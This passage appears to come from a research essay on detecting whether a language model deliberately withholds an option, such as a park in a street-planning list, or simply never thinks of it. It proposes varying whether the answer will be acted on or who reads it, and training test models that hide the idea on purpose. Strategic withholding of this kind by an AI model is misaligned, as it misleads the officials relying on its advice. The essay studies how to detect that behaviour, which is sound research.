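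Dierking and colleagues' recognition test is a useful start. They say a model "can't" take a perspective if it fails to recognize the matching answer, and "won't" if it recognizes the answer but does not give it when told to. Most of the failures they found were "can't" failures. For the official's list, though, recognition would rule out only ignorance, because a model could recognize a good idea that it would never have thought of, as people often do.

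A better test would vary a condition that should affect the lists only if the model is withholding the option. An experimenter could request many lists for the same street, varying whether the city will act on the answer, who will read it, or whether the instructions explicitly allow unpopular measures. If the park appears in 2 percent of the lists under every condition, the simpler explanation is that the model rarely comes up with it. If it appears in 60 percent when the city won't act on the answer and 2 percent when it will, the model can evidently come up with the park unaided, and something about the real decision keeps it off the list.

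New wording can also change which options the model thinks of, so the experimenter should track options that the model has no apparent reason to withhold, such as barriers for houses. If these become rarer by the same amount as the park, the new wording probably explains both declines. A negative result would be less informative than a positive one, because a model that withheld the park under every condition would look the same as one that never thought of it.

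Researchers could check the test by building models for which they already know the answer. They could train one copy to leave the park out of its lists but still use the idea in other tasks, and train another on examples that make the park extremely rare without discouraging it. If the test cannot distinguish the copies, it cannot settle the question for a model whose training history is unknown.
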